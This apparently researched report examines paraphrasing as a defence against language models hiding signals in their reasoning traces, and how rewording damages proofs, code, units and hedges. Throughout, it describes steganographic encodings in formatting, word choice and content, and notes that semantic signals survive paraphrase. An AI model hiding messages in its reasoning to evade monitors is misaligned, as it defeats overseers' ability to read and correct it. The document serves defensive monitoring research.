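# Performance and fidelity costs of paraphrasing technical reasoning, proofs and code

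## Why AI output is reworded and what rewording can lose

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece. Many current models write out intermediate working before they answer. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, a chain of thought or a scratchpad. Developers read these traces, or have other models read them, to find out what a system is doing and why. This practice depends on the text meaning what it appears to mean. But a trace could also carry information in features that an ordinary reader would ignore, such as the choice between two synonyms or two styles of list. This information is called a hidden signal, and hiding it in innocent-looking text is called steganography.

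Paraphrasing is a simple countermeasure. A second language model, the paraphraser, is instructed to rewrite the first model's text without changing its meaning. Ideally, this preserves everything the text states and removes anything else carried by its wording or layout. The new version may go to a person, a monitoring program, another model, or back to the first model, which then continues from its own reworded notes. In an early test, described in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) found that under the right conditions paraphrasing limited even their best encodings to about 3 bits (three yes-or-no answers) per kilobyte of text.

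There is little evidence that deployed models hide reasoning in this way. Roger and Greenblatt had to train the behaviour into a model before they could study it. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, Roger (2025) then used paraphrasing to test for signals that nobody had planted. He trained one copy of a base model on original traces and another on paraphrased ones, and compared their accuracy. If the second copy does worse, the original wording may have helped the model reach its answers. Anthropic ran the same test for its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, using 9,000 mathematics transcripts, and the two copies performed very similarly. Concern remains, partly because newer models have more control over what their traces contain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the most capable the company has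 tested at controlling its own reasoning text. The company takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, though having the ability does not show that the model hides anything.

### Where a hidden signal can sit

How much of a signal a paraphraser can remove depends on where the signal is. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three locations. A structural signal is in the formatting, such as the use of numbers or dashes in a list. A syntactic signal is in the choice of words or phrasing, such as "big" instead of "large". A semantic signal is in what the text says. For example, a summary of a loan application could be accurate whether or not it mentions the applicant's schooling.

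Uniform formatting removes the list signal, and a new choice of words can remove the synonym signal. But a rewrite that preserves the loan summary's meaning also preserves its signal, because the mention of schooling is part of that meaning. Anwar and colleagues planted two signals of each type in loan summaries, and both semantic signals survived almost intact, even when the paraphraser replaced most of the original phrases.

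This makes Anthropic's test less reassuring. Two copies of a model may perform alike because the traces contained no hidden signal, or because the signal survived the paraphrasing and both copies learned it. Anwar and colleagues concede that mathematics leaves less room for semantic signals than loan summaries do, but some room remains, because the approach a solver tries first could carry information.

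### Free rewording and canonicalization

Free rewording and canonicalization can both strip a signal from wording or layout. In free rewording, a language model chooses new words, order and structure. Light rewording keeps most of the original phrases, while heavy rewording replaces most of them. Canonicalization uses fixed rules to convert all texts that are equivalent under those rules to the same standard form. Two small examples are a rule that turns every list into a numbered list and a code formatter that puts one space on each side of every operator.

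A rewrite can change a text a great deal without removing any information. Suppose a text encodes one bit in the choice between a bulleted and a numbered list, with each style equally likely. A rewrite that makes every list numbered removes the bit, as does one that picks the style by tossing a coin. But a rewrite that always swaps the two styles changes every list and preserves the whole bit, because a receiver who knows about the swap can reverse it. A paraphraser that randomly switches the style one time in ten preserves only 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty that the switching adds.

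Rewording therefore removes a signal through standardization or randomness, as the discussion under Roger's post also noted. His paraphraser used both, since it followed a set of style rules and sampled its words partly at random. Canonicalization only standardizes, so it erases every variation its rules cover and leaves the rest untouched. Free rewording changes much more, including phrasing and sentence order, but nobody can list the changes in advance. It can also add a signal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) both describe models that picked up a paraphraser's preference for an animal by training on rewordings that kept the original meaning.

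### Fidelity and performance

Rewording can reduce both fidelity and performance, and a single score will not capture both losses. Fidelity is how far the rewritten text still says or does exactly what the original did. Performance loss is the drop in task accuracy when a model works from the rewritten text or trains on it. Roger and Greenblatt wrote this drop as δP = P₁ − P₂, where P₁ is the score before paraphrasing and P₂ is the score after. Their score was the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer. On mathematics questions, they ignored whether the final answer was correct and graded only the apparent quality of the working. A paraphrase can therefore change a number or break a step and still give a small δP, provided that the result reads well.

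Paraphrasing can reduce fidelity while barely affecting performance. In one of the traces that Roger printed, the model correctly computes csc 330° as −2, then writes "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." The paraphrase has "This is wrong. Let's double-check this computation." It calls a correct result wrong, where the original only paused to check it. A few lines earlier, the same paraphrase gives the sine of 30° as "about" one half, when it is exactly one half. Yet the model trained on paraphrases like this one scored very close to the model trained on the originals. Such slips may be rare, or a model may be able to learn well despite many of them, and the accuracy figure alone is not enough to tell which.

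Performance can also drop when no meaning is lost. Roger warned that a model may do worse with paraphrased notes because they look unlike the notes it is used to. In an exploratory run, he asked a model to divide its thoughts into tagged blocks, with no paraphrasing, and its accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, fell by 7%. Anyone who treats a performance drop as proof of lost meaning or a removed signal has to rule out this effect first.

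### Why precise text breaks

Rewording ordinary prose does little harm because the same thing can be said in many acceptable ways and the text has a good deal of redundancy. In most letters, "the meeting ran late" and "the meeting went on longer than planned" are interchangeable. If one word is slightly off, the words around it usually make the meaning clear.

A formula has few acceptable forms and little redundancy, so a small change can alter its meaning and still leave a well-formed statement, as replacing ≤ with < does. Reordering the words around a quantifier, a word that fixes how many things a claim covers, can also change the meaning. "For every whole number there is a larger one" is true, but "There is a whole number larger than every other" is false, although it uses nearly the same words. A paraphraser instructed to vary its sentence structure might well write "there is a larger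 number for every number", which a hurried reader could take either way. Technical terms with formal definitions also can't be freely replaced with synonyms. To a mathematician an increasing sequence is different from a non-decreasing one, and the median of a set of timings is not their average.

Technical statements have few acceptable forms, which also limits how much information their wording can hide. A passage with N interchangeable wordings can hide at most log₂ N bits in the choice among them. A sentence with sixteen equally good phrasings can hide up to 4 bits, and an inequality with four equivalent forms in common use can hide up to 2. Rewriting the inequality therefore removes little hidden information, at a high risk of changing its meaning. The surrounding prose has more room for a hidden signal and can be reworded more safely.

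Code, though technical, contains many arbitrary choices, such as variable names, comments and the order of independent statements. Roger and Greenblatt foresaw two difficulties in paraphrasing it, both of which grow when the paraphraser is weaker than the model whose text it rewrites. First, the paraphraser may not understand the code well enough. The order of two function calls might carry a signal, but to swap them safely the paraphraser has to know whether the second depends on the first, which can take deep knowledge of the whole program. Second, the paraphraser may be unable to generate a replacement. A large prime number in cryptographic code might hold a message, and a paraphraser could suspect this without being able to produce another suitable prime. Their experiments covered general instructions and mathematics questions, but not datasets of code or scientific papers. They expected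 that such material might need "reliable standardization techniques" instead of paraphrasing, but left open how well standardization would work.

### A worked example

The following invented passage contains a claim with its proof, a line of code, a measurement and a hedge.

> Every composite number n has a divisor d with 2 ≤ d ≤ √n. To see this, write n = ab with 1 < a ≤ b; then a² ≤ ab = n. The search can therefore start at d = 2, go up by one each time, and run under the condition `while d * d <= n:`. On 1,000 test inputs the median time was 0.25 ms, which suggests that the method may be fast enough for the full data set.

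A paraphraser that aims for fresh vocabulary and smooth sentences could plausibly return this:

> Every composite number n has a divisor greater than 1 that is below its square root, because if n = ab, then a² cannot exceed n. So it is enough to start with d = 2 and add one on each pass of the loop `while d * d < n:`. Tests on about a thousand inputs took a quarter of a second on average, which shows that the method is fast enough for the full data set.

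| Content | Original | Rewording | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | d ≤ √n | "below the square root" | "At most" has become "less than". The claim now fails for n = 9, whose only divisor between 1 and 9 is 3, exactly √9. |
| Proof step | 1 < a ≤ b | condition missing | Without a ≤ b the step is invalid: 10 = 5 × 2 gives a² = 25. |
| Code | `d * d <= n` | `d * d < n` | For n = 9 the loop stops before it tries d = 3, and the program takes 9 for a prime. |
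| Number | median of 0.25 ms, 1,000 inputs | "a quarter of a second on average", "about a thousand" | The time is a thousand times too long, the median has become an average, and an exact count has become a rough one. |
| Hedge | "suggests that the method may be" | "shows that the method is" | A tentative reading has become a finding. |

The second version reads at least as well as the first, and a reader who had only that version would have trouble finding the faults. The claim and the code changed in the same direction, so they still agree with each other. Running the program would not help much either, because the altered loop gives a wrong answer only when n is the square of a prime. There are four such numbers between 2 and 100 (4, 9, 25 and 49) and 168 between 2 and one million. A model that relied on the reworded passage would correctly decide that 35 is not prime but would wrongly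 decide that 49 is. The fidelity loss is the same in both cases, but it hurts performance only when the task depends on the altered part.

The changes to the number and the hedge are just as plausible. In the heavier of the two prompts they tested, Anwar and colleagues instructed the paraphraser to preserve both the figure and the degree of uncertainty in a phrase like "roughly 37%". One of the resulting summaries still turned a year's expenses into a month's without changing the amount.

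A code formatter would have changed none of these items. In the original passage, it could at most have adjusted the spacing of the `while` line. The operator and the four English sentences would have stayed the same, along with any signal in the sentences' wording.

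## How loss of meaning is measured

Measures of fidelity range from counting shared words to proving that two statements are equivalent. Stronger measures generally work on fewer kinds of text. An invented example shows what each measure can detect. A note contains the claim "f(n) is at most 3n for all n at least 2", where n is a whole number, and a paraphraser returns "f(n) is less than 3n for all n greater than 2".

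The rewording changes the claim in two ways. It rules out f(n) = 3n, which makes the claim stronger, and it no longer covers n = 2, which makes the claim weaker. Neither version implies the other. If f(n) = 3n, the original is true and the rewording is false. If f(2) = 7 and f(n) = 0 for every other n, the original is false and the rewording is true.

| Measure | What it takes in | What it outputs | Result for the example |
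|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The words or characters of both texts | A share in common | 64%, higher than for some correct rewordings |
| Embedding similarity | A vector for each text | A closeness score | Probably high |
| Model as judge | Both texts and a rating instruction | A rating or verdict | Depends on the model and the instruction |
| Number comparison | The numbers in both texts | Missing and added numbers | No difference |
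| Parsing | A structured record of each text | Differing fields, or a score | Two differences, if the record has fields for them |
| Tests | A program and chosen inputs with expected outputs | Pass or fail | A failure, if a test uses n = 2 |
| Differential fuzzing | Two programs and many generated inputs | Any input on which they disagree | A disagreement, once n = 2 comes up |
| Proof checker | Two formal statements and a proof that they are equivalent | Accept or reject | No valid proof exists for a general f |

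### Word overlap and embeddings

ROUGE-L, a common overlap measure, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here the series is "f(n) is 3n for all n 2", which is seven words out of eleven, counting f(n) and 3n as one word each, so the score is 64%. If the sentence were part of a 200-word proof that was otherwise unchanged, the score would be 98%.

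A correct rewording can score lower. "3n is an upper bound for f(n) whenever n ≥ 2" keeps the meaning but shares only four words in order with the original, so it scores 36%. Overlap therefore ranks the false version above the faithful one. It is especially unsuitable for judging a paraphraser meant to replace the original wording, since a low score may only mean that the paraphraser did so. Edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into the other, has the same weakness, since replacing ≤ with < changes only one character.

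Embedding similarity is less sensitive to new wording. A model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. Synonyms therefore lower the score only slightly. But a changed bound or a dropped "not" may also lower it only slightly, because the text is still about the same thing.

### A model as judge

A language model can compare the original with the paraphrase and rate how well the paraphrase preserves the meaning. In principle, it can accept synonyms, converted units and reordered sentences and still flag a wrong inequality. But it may miss a single altered symbol in fluent text, as a person might.

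Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, compared judges and simpler measures with scores from purpose-built parsers. They used 9,851 pairs of documents, each consisting of an original and a version that a model had edited and then tried to restore. The best judge, GPT 5.4, had a rank correlation of 0.634 with the parser scores. Many pairs were easy because the second document was obviously too short or too long. On the roughly 4,600 pairs whose documents were similar in length, the correlation fell to 0.474. Squaring these correlations shows that the judge accounted for 40% of the variation in ranking on all pairs and 22% on the harder ones. The paper's statement that generic measures capture at most 25% of the variance holds only for the harder pairs.

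On those pairs, ROUGE-L, edit distance and one of the embedding models each had a correlation of about 0.40. BERTScore, which compares embeddings word by word, had a correlation of 0.284, probably because it could process only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of documents that were several thousand tokens long. Overlap measures lowered scores for harmless changes, whereas embeddings and judges gave high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors, which is the more dangerous mistake in technical text.

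The comparison may be a little unfair to the judges. It assumes the parser score is correct, although a judge could reasonably give a lost footnote less weight than the parser does. Laban and colleagues also asked for one rating per document. A judge that checked one claim at a time might do better, but it would cost more than the roughly $4 per 1,000 ratings they paid for GPT 5.4.

### Comparing the numbers

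A short script can extract every number from both texts and list those that are missing or new. This check is easy to run and exact, but it catches few changes in meaning. Both versions of the example contain one 3 and one 2, so they match. The script would also accept "fell from 5 to 3" as a rewording of "rose from 3 to 5". Unless it extracted units too, it would accept 0.25 seconds in place of 0.25 milliseconds. The loan summary that turned a year's expenses into a month's would pass for the same reason.

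Comparing numbers can also produce false alarms. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) compared the numbers in 200 questions with those in 400 paraphrases, written by a small model told to preserve every number. The numbers differed in 13 paraphrases (3.25%), but all 13 expressed equivalent quantities, such as "10 years" for "a decade". Six paraphrases broke off mid-sentence, yet these seem to have passed the check, since none of the 13 mismatches involved a lost quantity.

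One of their paraphrases has a different problem. The original question described someone with five pen pals who "stopped writing to two", but the paraphrase mentioned "the remaining 3", so the reader no longer has to do the subtraction. The answer is the same, but a similar change to a reasoning trace would remove a step that a monitor might want to see.

### Parsing into records

Parsing takes more preparation. One program converts each text into a record with named fields, and a second program compares the fields. In the example, the record could hold the function (f), the relation (≤), the bound (3n), the start of the range (2) and whether the range includes its start (yes). The rewording changes the relation and the last field. Rules can make equivalent wordings match. For whole numbers, "n greater than 1" and "n at least 2" should produce the same record.

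Laban and colleagues wrote a parser and a scoring rule for each of 52 kinds of document. Their recipe parser extracts ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, and neither does reordering the ingredients, but writing 800 g instead of 200 g lowers it a lot. They checked each scoring rule by deleting K of a document's N blocks, which had to bring the score down to 1 − K/N or lower.

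The parser cannot detect changes to anything it has no field for. If it recorded a theorem's bound but not the relation, it would miss half of what went wrong in the example. A parser can also reject a good text over a trivial difference in format. Laban and colleagues found such cases by inspecting very low scores and corrected the parsers.

An overall score can also hide how much an error matters. If a paraphraser corrupts one of fifty equally weighted inequalities in a proof, the proof scores 98%, even if every later step depends on that inequality and no longer holds. Ordinary mathematical prose is also harder to score because no ready-made parser exists for it. A language model can extract the fields instead, but its misreadings then introduce errors into the measurement.

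### Running tests

Code allows a more direct check, because one can run it. Suppose f(n) = 2n + 2, and rewriting changes a program's condition from `n >= 2 and f(n) <= 3*n` to `n > 2 and f(n) < 3*n`. The two conditions agree on every whole number except 2, where the original is true (6 ≤ 6) and the new one is false.

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. Tests at n = 1, 5 and 100 would all pass here, and only a test at n = 2 would fail. Passing therefore shows only that the program behaves as expected on the tested inputs. Tests also don't check comments or variable names. If a comment reads "sorted from largest to smallest" above code that does the opposite, the program still runs correctly.

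Weaker automatic checks can also accept edits that don't fix the fault they were meant to fix. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a writing system that edits a few lines of a manuscript at a time and keeps an edit only if the document still compiles and passes a check on its evidence. In one test, every edit that compiled also passed the evidence check. After a change to the instructions, the system accepted all its edits, but only 84.9% of them met a stricter test of whether they had fixed the fault.

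### Differential fuzzing

A rewritten program should be functionally equivalent to the original, meaning that both give the same output on every permitted input. Differential fuzzing looks for violations by running both programs on a large number of generated inputs and reporting any input on which the outputs differ. Nobody has to work out the right answers, because the original program's outputs serve as the reference. This also suits the purpose better than ordinary testing, because a faithful rewrite keeps the original's bugs. A paraphraser that silently fixed a bug would hide it from the code's reviewers.

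A single disagreement proves that the programs are not equivalent, but finding none is much weaker evidence that they are, and its strength depends on the inputs tested. With whole numbers drawn at random between 1 and one million, 1,000 draws have only about a 0.1% chance of including n = 2. A generator that deliberately tries small numbers and the values around each boundary in the code would find it almost immediately. The altered loop in the earlier worked example is easier to catch because it fails on 168 numbers up to one million, so 1,000 random inputs would expose it about 15% of the time and 10,000 about 81% of the time.

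Whoever runs the comparison also has to decide what counts as an input and an output, and whether two programs count as different if one rounds the last decimal place differently, raises a different error message or takes ten times as long. Programs that use the clock or random numbers need the same clock reading and random numbers on both sides, or their outputs will differ even if the programs are equivalent. Like testing, fuzzing does not check comments and names, which often contain much of the information a human reader relies on.

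### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. To measure fidelity with a proof checker, a researcher writes both statements in that language and tries to prove that each implies the other. If the checker accepts the proof, the statements are equivalent in every case, which fuzzing cannot establish when there are infinitely many inputs. If nobody finds a proof, the statements may still be equivalent, but a counterexample, such as f(n) = 3n here, shows that they are not.

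This comparison can miss a change in meaning when both versions are true, because any two true statements imply each other. With f(n) = 2n + 2, both versions of the example are true for every n they cover, so the checker would accept a proof that they are equivalent even though the rewording changed the claim. To prevent this, the proof has to work for an arbitrary f. More generally, it may use only what the original text had already established at that point.

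The other weak point is translation, because the checker works only on formal versions of the English sentences. Autoformalization, or machine translation into formal language, can introduce an error or remove one. It might produce the usual ≤ 3n and n ≥ 2 where the reworded sentence has "less than 3n" and "greater than 2", and the damaged sentence would pass. Formal proof also can't detect a shift in expressed confidence, such as a change to the hedge in "this probably generalizes".

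### Round trips and DELEGATE-52

When an edit is supposed to change a text's content, evaluators can't measure loss by comparing the result directly with the original. Round-trip testing instead asks the model to make the edit and then reverse it. For example, if a model converts a ledger from dollars to euros and back, any difference from the original ledger counts as loss. This method doesn't require a human to write a reference answer for the euro version.

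Laban and colleagues built a benchmark called DELEGATE-52 on this idea. Its 52 domains include Python code, crystallography, accounting, sheet music and recipes. Each domain has about six real documents, most of them 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and each document comes with 5 to 10 reversible editing tasks. In one task, the model splits an organization's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. The model receives each instruction in a new session, with no memory of earlier ones, along with some related but irrelevant files. It completes ten round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, and the parser for that domain then compares the result with the starting document.

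All 19 models lost content. The best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, ended at 80.9%, 73.1% and 71.5%, an average loss of about 25%. The average loss across all the models was about half. Python was the only domain in which most models reached the 98% that Laban and colleagues required to call a model ready, and 17 of the 19 worked losslessly there. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached 98% in only 11 domains.

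Weaker and stronger models also failed differently. The analysis counted missing items as deletion and the rest of the loss as corruption, meaning items that were present but wrong. Deletion made up 70–73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22–27% for the two Claude models. Deletion shortens a document, so a simple length check may find it, but finding corruption usually requires a reader or program that knows what the content should be.

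Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test of how well content survives, not of whether users get what they need. It adds that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialized tools. In the benchmark, giving four GPT models basic tools for handling files and running code lowered their scores by about 6 points on average, though Laban and colleagues did not try to optimize that setup. GPT 4o, from November 2024, kept 14.7%, and GPT 5.4, from March 2026, kept 71.5%. On that trend, later models probably lose less, but there seem to be no published scores for them.

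DELEGATE-52 tests editing, not paraphrasing. Its method excludes stylistic rewriting because a model asked to undo "say this in different words" could produce any number of acceptable texts. The parsers would still be useful for paraphrasing, and the test would be simpler. A faithful paraphrase should yield the same record as the original, so the model would not need to reverse it.

Surprisingly, documents with repetitive structure and many numbers survived the benchmark's single round trips with GPT 5.2 somewhat better than natural prose did. Precise text can be fragile and still survive these edits, because the instructions tell the model to leave most values as they are, and copying a ledger entry is easy. A paraphraser has to find new wording, and in precise text most new wordings are wrong. The Python result therefore shows that good models can carry code through a series of edits, but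 not that they can reword code freely without changing its behaviour.

### How loss compounds

A system may paraphrase the same text many times, for example whenever a model continues from its own reworded notes. Extrapolating from a single pass can overstate the total loss. If each pass keeps the same share r of the content, k passes keep rᵏ. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% after one round trip, which predicts 0.968¹⁰ ≈ 72% after ten, but it kept 80.9%, equivalent to about 97.9% per trip.

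| Model | Kept after 1 round trip | Predicted after 10 | Kept after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |

The prediction is too pessimistic for all five models, but by very different amounts. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one trip and 16 points apart after ten, so a single trip is a poor predictor even of which of two models will do better over many trips.

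One reason is that an average conceals differences between documents. If one document in ten lost 32% on every trip and the others lost nothing, the average after one trip would be 96.8%, the same as Gemini's, but after ten trips it would still be about 90%, because only a tenth of the documents would be damaged. Gemini's actual losses were similarly uneven. Laban and colleagues counted any drop of 10 points or more in one round trip as a critical failure. Only 6.5% of Gemini's runs had one on the first trip, and 38.1% had at least one by the tenth, but these failures accounted for 86% of its total loss.

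Repetition also slows the loss. Most documents had fewer than ten editing tasks, so some tasks were repeated. When Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 repeat a single edit and its reverse ten times, it kept about 87%, compared with 67% on the same documents when the edits varied. Repetition can't fully explain why GPT 5.4 did better than predicted, because no task recurred in the first five trips and it was already ahead by then, with 79.4% against a predicted 75%. Gemini's drops add up to 22.2 points per run, but its net loss was 19.1, so it must have regained about 3 points on later trips, perhaps because a later edit restored something or put a file back into a form the parser could read.

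For anyone checking a paraphraser, how unevenly the loss is spread across texts probably matters more than the exact curve. If 6.5% of rewritten texts contain a serious error and the rest are nearly perfect, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has about a 26% chance of seeing no serious error. The share of texts with a serious error is worth reporting alongside the average loss, because an average of 3.2% could mean small losses in every text or severe losses in a few.

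It is less clear whether repeated paraphrasing follows the same curve. Repeating one instruction should slow the loss, but a paraphraser that samples its words at random makes different changes on each pass. The closest evidence is a medical study, *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), in which a model rephrased clinical notes five times, working each time from its previous output. New models trained on each generation of notes predicted hospital readmission about equally well throughout, but they got steadily worse at assigning ICD codes, the standard codes for diagnoses, in some cases by a large margin. This was because the rephrased notes had lost fine clinical detail, which measuring readmission alone would not have revealed.

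## Numbers, units and notation under light and heavy rewording

Light rewording preserves most figures but also most hidden signals, and heavy rewording preserves fewer of both. Anwar and colleagues measured both effects on the same texts in their loan-summary experiment. The texts are short and financial, so the results apply more to amounts, durations and units than to formulas, for which there is much less evidence.

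### The loan-summary experiment

In the experiment, a model summarized a loan application, and a decoder accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only the summary. The correct decision was always to accept English applicants and reject Welsh ones. The summaries did not mention nationality, and the applicants' finances pointed to the correct decision only about 70% of the time, so a decoder could score far above 70% only by reading a hidden signal.

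The team planted six signals: two structural, two syntactic and two semantic. For each signal, they trained a copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, to write summaries carrying the signal and to make decisions from them. The training prompts never stated the rule behind the signal, so the model had to learn it from the pattern. All six decoders then scored 100% on new summaries.

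Next, the untrained version of the same model paraphrased 1,000 new summaries per signal, and the paraphrases were given to the decoders. The drop in a decoder's accuracy would measure how much of the signal was lost if paraphrasing changed only the wording, but the paraphraser also changed some of the content, which makes the drop harder to interpret.

Anwar and colleagues compared a light and a heavy paraphrasing prompt. In the light prompt, adapted from the one Roger used on mathematics notes, they told the paraphraser to keep the structure, the order of the steps and every detail, and to use a set of standard phrases. In the heavy prompt, they warned that the original might hide information in anything from punctuation to sentence length. They told the paraphraser to preserve every fact but choose its own vocabulary and sentence breaks, and its own order where order carried no meaning.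 Depending on the signal, 27–54% of the two-word sequences in the light paraphrases were new, compared with 68–84% in the heavy ones.

### What each prompt removed and damaged

To measure fidelity, the team had the base model compare 100 originals per signal with their paraphrases and label each paraphrase "preserved" or "degraded". Chance accuracy for the decoder in the table is about 50%.

| Hidden signal | Decoder accuracy after light prompt | Decoder accuracy after heavy prompt | Degraded by light prompt | Degraded by heavy prompt |
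|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural A | 100% | 61% | 2% | 12% |
| Structural B | 96% | 74% | 4% | 12% |
| Syntactic A | 84% | 38% | 5% | 24% |
| Syntactic B | 50% | 52% | 0% | 16% |
| Semantic A | 100% | 95% | 3% | 19% |
| Semantic B | 100% | 100% | 6% | 14% |
| All six | | | 3% | 16% |

The light prompt preserved the content in 97% of pairs, but it completely removed only one signal, syntactic B. Decoders still recovered the other five with 84–100% accuracy. One reason is that the paraphraser did not always follow its instructions. The light prompt specified a consistent numbered list format, but one published paraphrase has a numbered list and another still has its original dashes.

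The judge found no degraded content in the 100 pairs for the one signal that was completely removed. A paraphraser can evidently remove a signal without heavy rewriting if it happens to change the feature that carries it. Nobody knows in advance which feature that is, so the heavy prompt has the paraphraser change almost everything.

The heavy prompt weakened all four structural and syntactic signals, though accuracy alone does not show how much of each survived. The applicants' finances could explain most of the decoder's 74% accuracy on structural B, so Anwar and colleagues trained another decoder on 1,500 ordinary summaries without any signal. The decoder trained with the signal still beat this one by 8 points, so some of the signal probably survived. On syntactic A, the decoder's 38% accuracy is worse than guessing. Reversing its answers would make it right 62% of the time, so the paraphrases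 may have kept a faint trace of the signal in reversed form.

Both semantic signals remained almost intact under the heavy prompt, but the judge found degraded content in 19% and 14% of the summaries in the same two sets. The paraphraser lost facts that readers needed and kept the signals that should be removed for monitoring.

The 16% figure for the heavy prompt is approximate, and the true rate of serious errors could be higher or lower. The judge was the same model as the paraphraser, so it could easily repeat the paraphraser's misreadings. It was also instructed to check whether every figure was "preserved exactly", which made it strict about harmless changes. For example, it labelled one electrician's summary degraded although every amount in the paraphrase is correct and just written out in words.

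Anwar and colleagues attribute the damage to the intensity of the rewriting. This fits the difference between the two prompts, but among the heavy paraphrases, more rewording did not consistently go with more damage. The heavy paraphrases for semantic A had the smallest share of new two-word sequences (68%), and the judge labelled 19% of these paraphrases degraded. For semantic B, 83% of the sequences were new, but the judge labelled only 14% of the paraphrases degraded. With 100 pairs per signal, each degradation rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so much of this variation may be chance.

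### The errors in the heavy paraphrases

The paper reproduces twelve heavy paraphrases that the judge labelled degraded, two for each signal. Twelve examples are too few to show how common each error is, but they show what goes wrong. The last column of the table shows whether a script that compares numbers, including those written as words, would flag the change.

| Change | Original | Heavy paraphrase | Does the script flag it? |
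|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts dropped | Expenses of $91,353 and an income of $80,929 | Expenses exceed earnings, with no amounts | Yes |
| Unit changed | Annual expenses of $18,742 | Monthly expenses of $18,742 | No |
| Duration inflated | 12 years in the role | "a decade and a half" | Yes |
| Duration inconsistent | 9 years, given twice | "nine years", then "a decade" | Yes |
| Percentage made vague | Approximately 50.8% of income | "roughly half" | Yes |
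| Section lost | A paragraph about 16 years in one job | A heading and two words | Yes |
| Number added | A bachelor's degree | A "four-year academic qualification" | Yes |
| Amount written out | $38,608 | The same amount in words | No, and the value is correct |

The light paraphrases of the same twelve summaries contain none of these errors.

The largest error is the change from a yearly to a monthly figure. Expenses of $18,742 a month come to $224,904 a year, almost eight times the applicant's income of $28,400. But the paraphrase also says that yearly earnings exceed costs by $9,658, which is true only if the $18,742 covers a whole year. A careful reader could notice the contradiction and work out the right unit, but technical text often has no second figure to check against.

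The script would flag eight of the twelve paraphrases and pass four. Three of those four contain no changed figure, and the fourth is the one with the wrong unit.

The durations were probably inflated because a paraphraser that has to find new wording soon runs out of exact alternatives and turns to round numbers. "12 years" has few exact alternatives, perhaps only "twelve years" and "a dozen years", but many loose ones. In these examples, 8, 9 and 12 years became 10, 10 and 15.

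The "four-year" qualification came about differently. The paraphraser replaced a term with a description that added a detail not in the original. That detail may well be false, since a bachelor's degree in England or Wales usually takes three years. The same mistake can happen with technical terms, because a paraphraser that explains a term instead of repeating it has to supply the details itself.

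The paper's list of errors includes "$11,457" becoming "more than $11,000". But in the published example with that amount, the paraphrase keeps the exact figure, and the original also contained "over $11,000". The dropped amounts in the table are clearer evidence of lost precision.

A stronger paraphraser would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3.3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, and much more capable models are now available. But exact synonyms would be just as scarce for a stronger model, and no published study seems to have repeated the experiment with one.

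### Why vague figures favoured acceptance

To test whether the damage affected decisions, Anwar and colleagues ran the ordinary decoder on 2,000 summaries that carried no signal, before and after paraphrasing.

| Summaries | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on applications to accept | Accuracy on applications to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Light paraphrase | 67% | 69% | 66% |
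| Heavy paraphrase | 66% | 74% | 59% |

With the heavy paraphrases, overall accuracy fell by only 3 points, but the decoder accepted more applicants, both good and bad, without becoming better at recognizing the good ones. Its accuracy fell from 67% to 59% on applications it should have rejected and rose from 71% to 74% on those it should have accepted, though the rise is small enough to be chance. If the two groups were equal in size, the decoder accepted 52% of applicants when it read the original summaries and 57.5% when it read the heavy paraphrases.

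Anwar and colleagues attribute the shift to the kind of detail that was lost. The case for rejection usually rests on specific unfavorable facts, such as expenses of $91,353 against an income of $80,929, while the case for acceptance can rest on a general impression of stability. Vague wording therefore weakens the case for rejection more. "Expenses exceed earnings" could describe a shortfall of $10 as well as the actual $10,424, whereas a "decade-long career" sounds, if anything, better than eight years in a job.

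This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. In every published example where expenses exceeded income, the heavy paraphrase kept that fact even when it left out the amounts, so the decoder still had the most important information. The unit error also makes the applicant look much poorer, which favors rejection, not acceptance. And if the paraphraser damaged about 16% of these summaries, as it did with the others, an 8-point drop would require half of the damaged summaries of bad applicants to switch from rejection to acceptance. That seems like a lot when some of the damage is amounts written out in words.

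Unfamiliar style could account for part of the shift. The original summaries for structural A were longer and more analytical than the ones the ordinary decoder had trained on. Given these summaries, the decoder tended to accept everyone regardless of finances, and scored 48%. When the team had the decoder first rewrite each summary in its own style, it scored 65%. Heavy paraphrases also differ in style from the decoder's training summaries, so some of the extra acceptances may not be due to lost figures. Rerunning the decoder on heavy paraphrases with the correct figures restored would help separate the two causes.

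### Why the error rates differ

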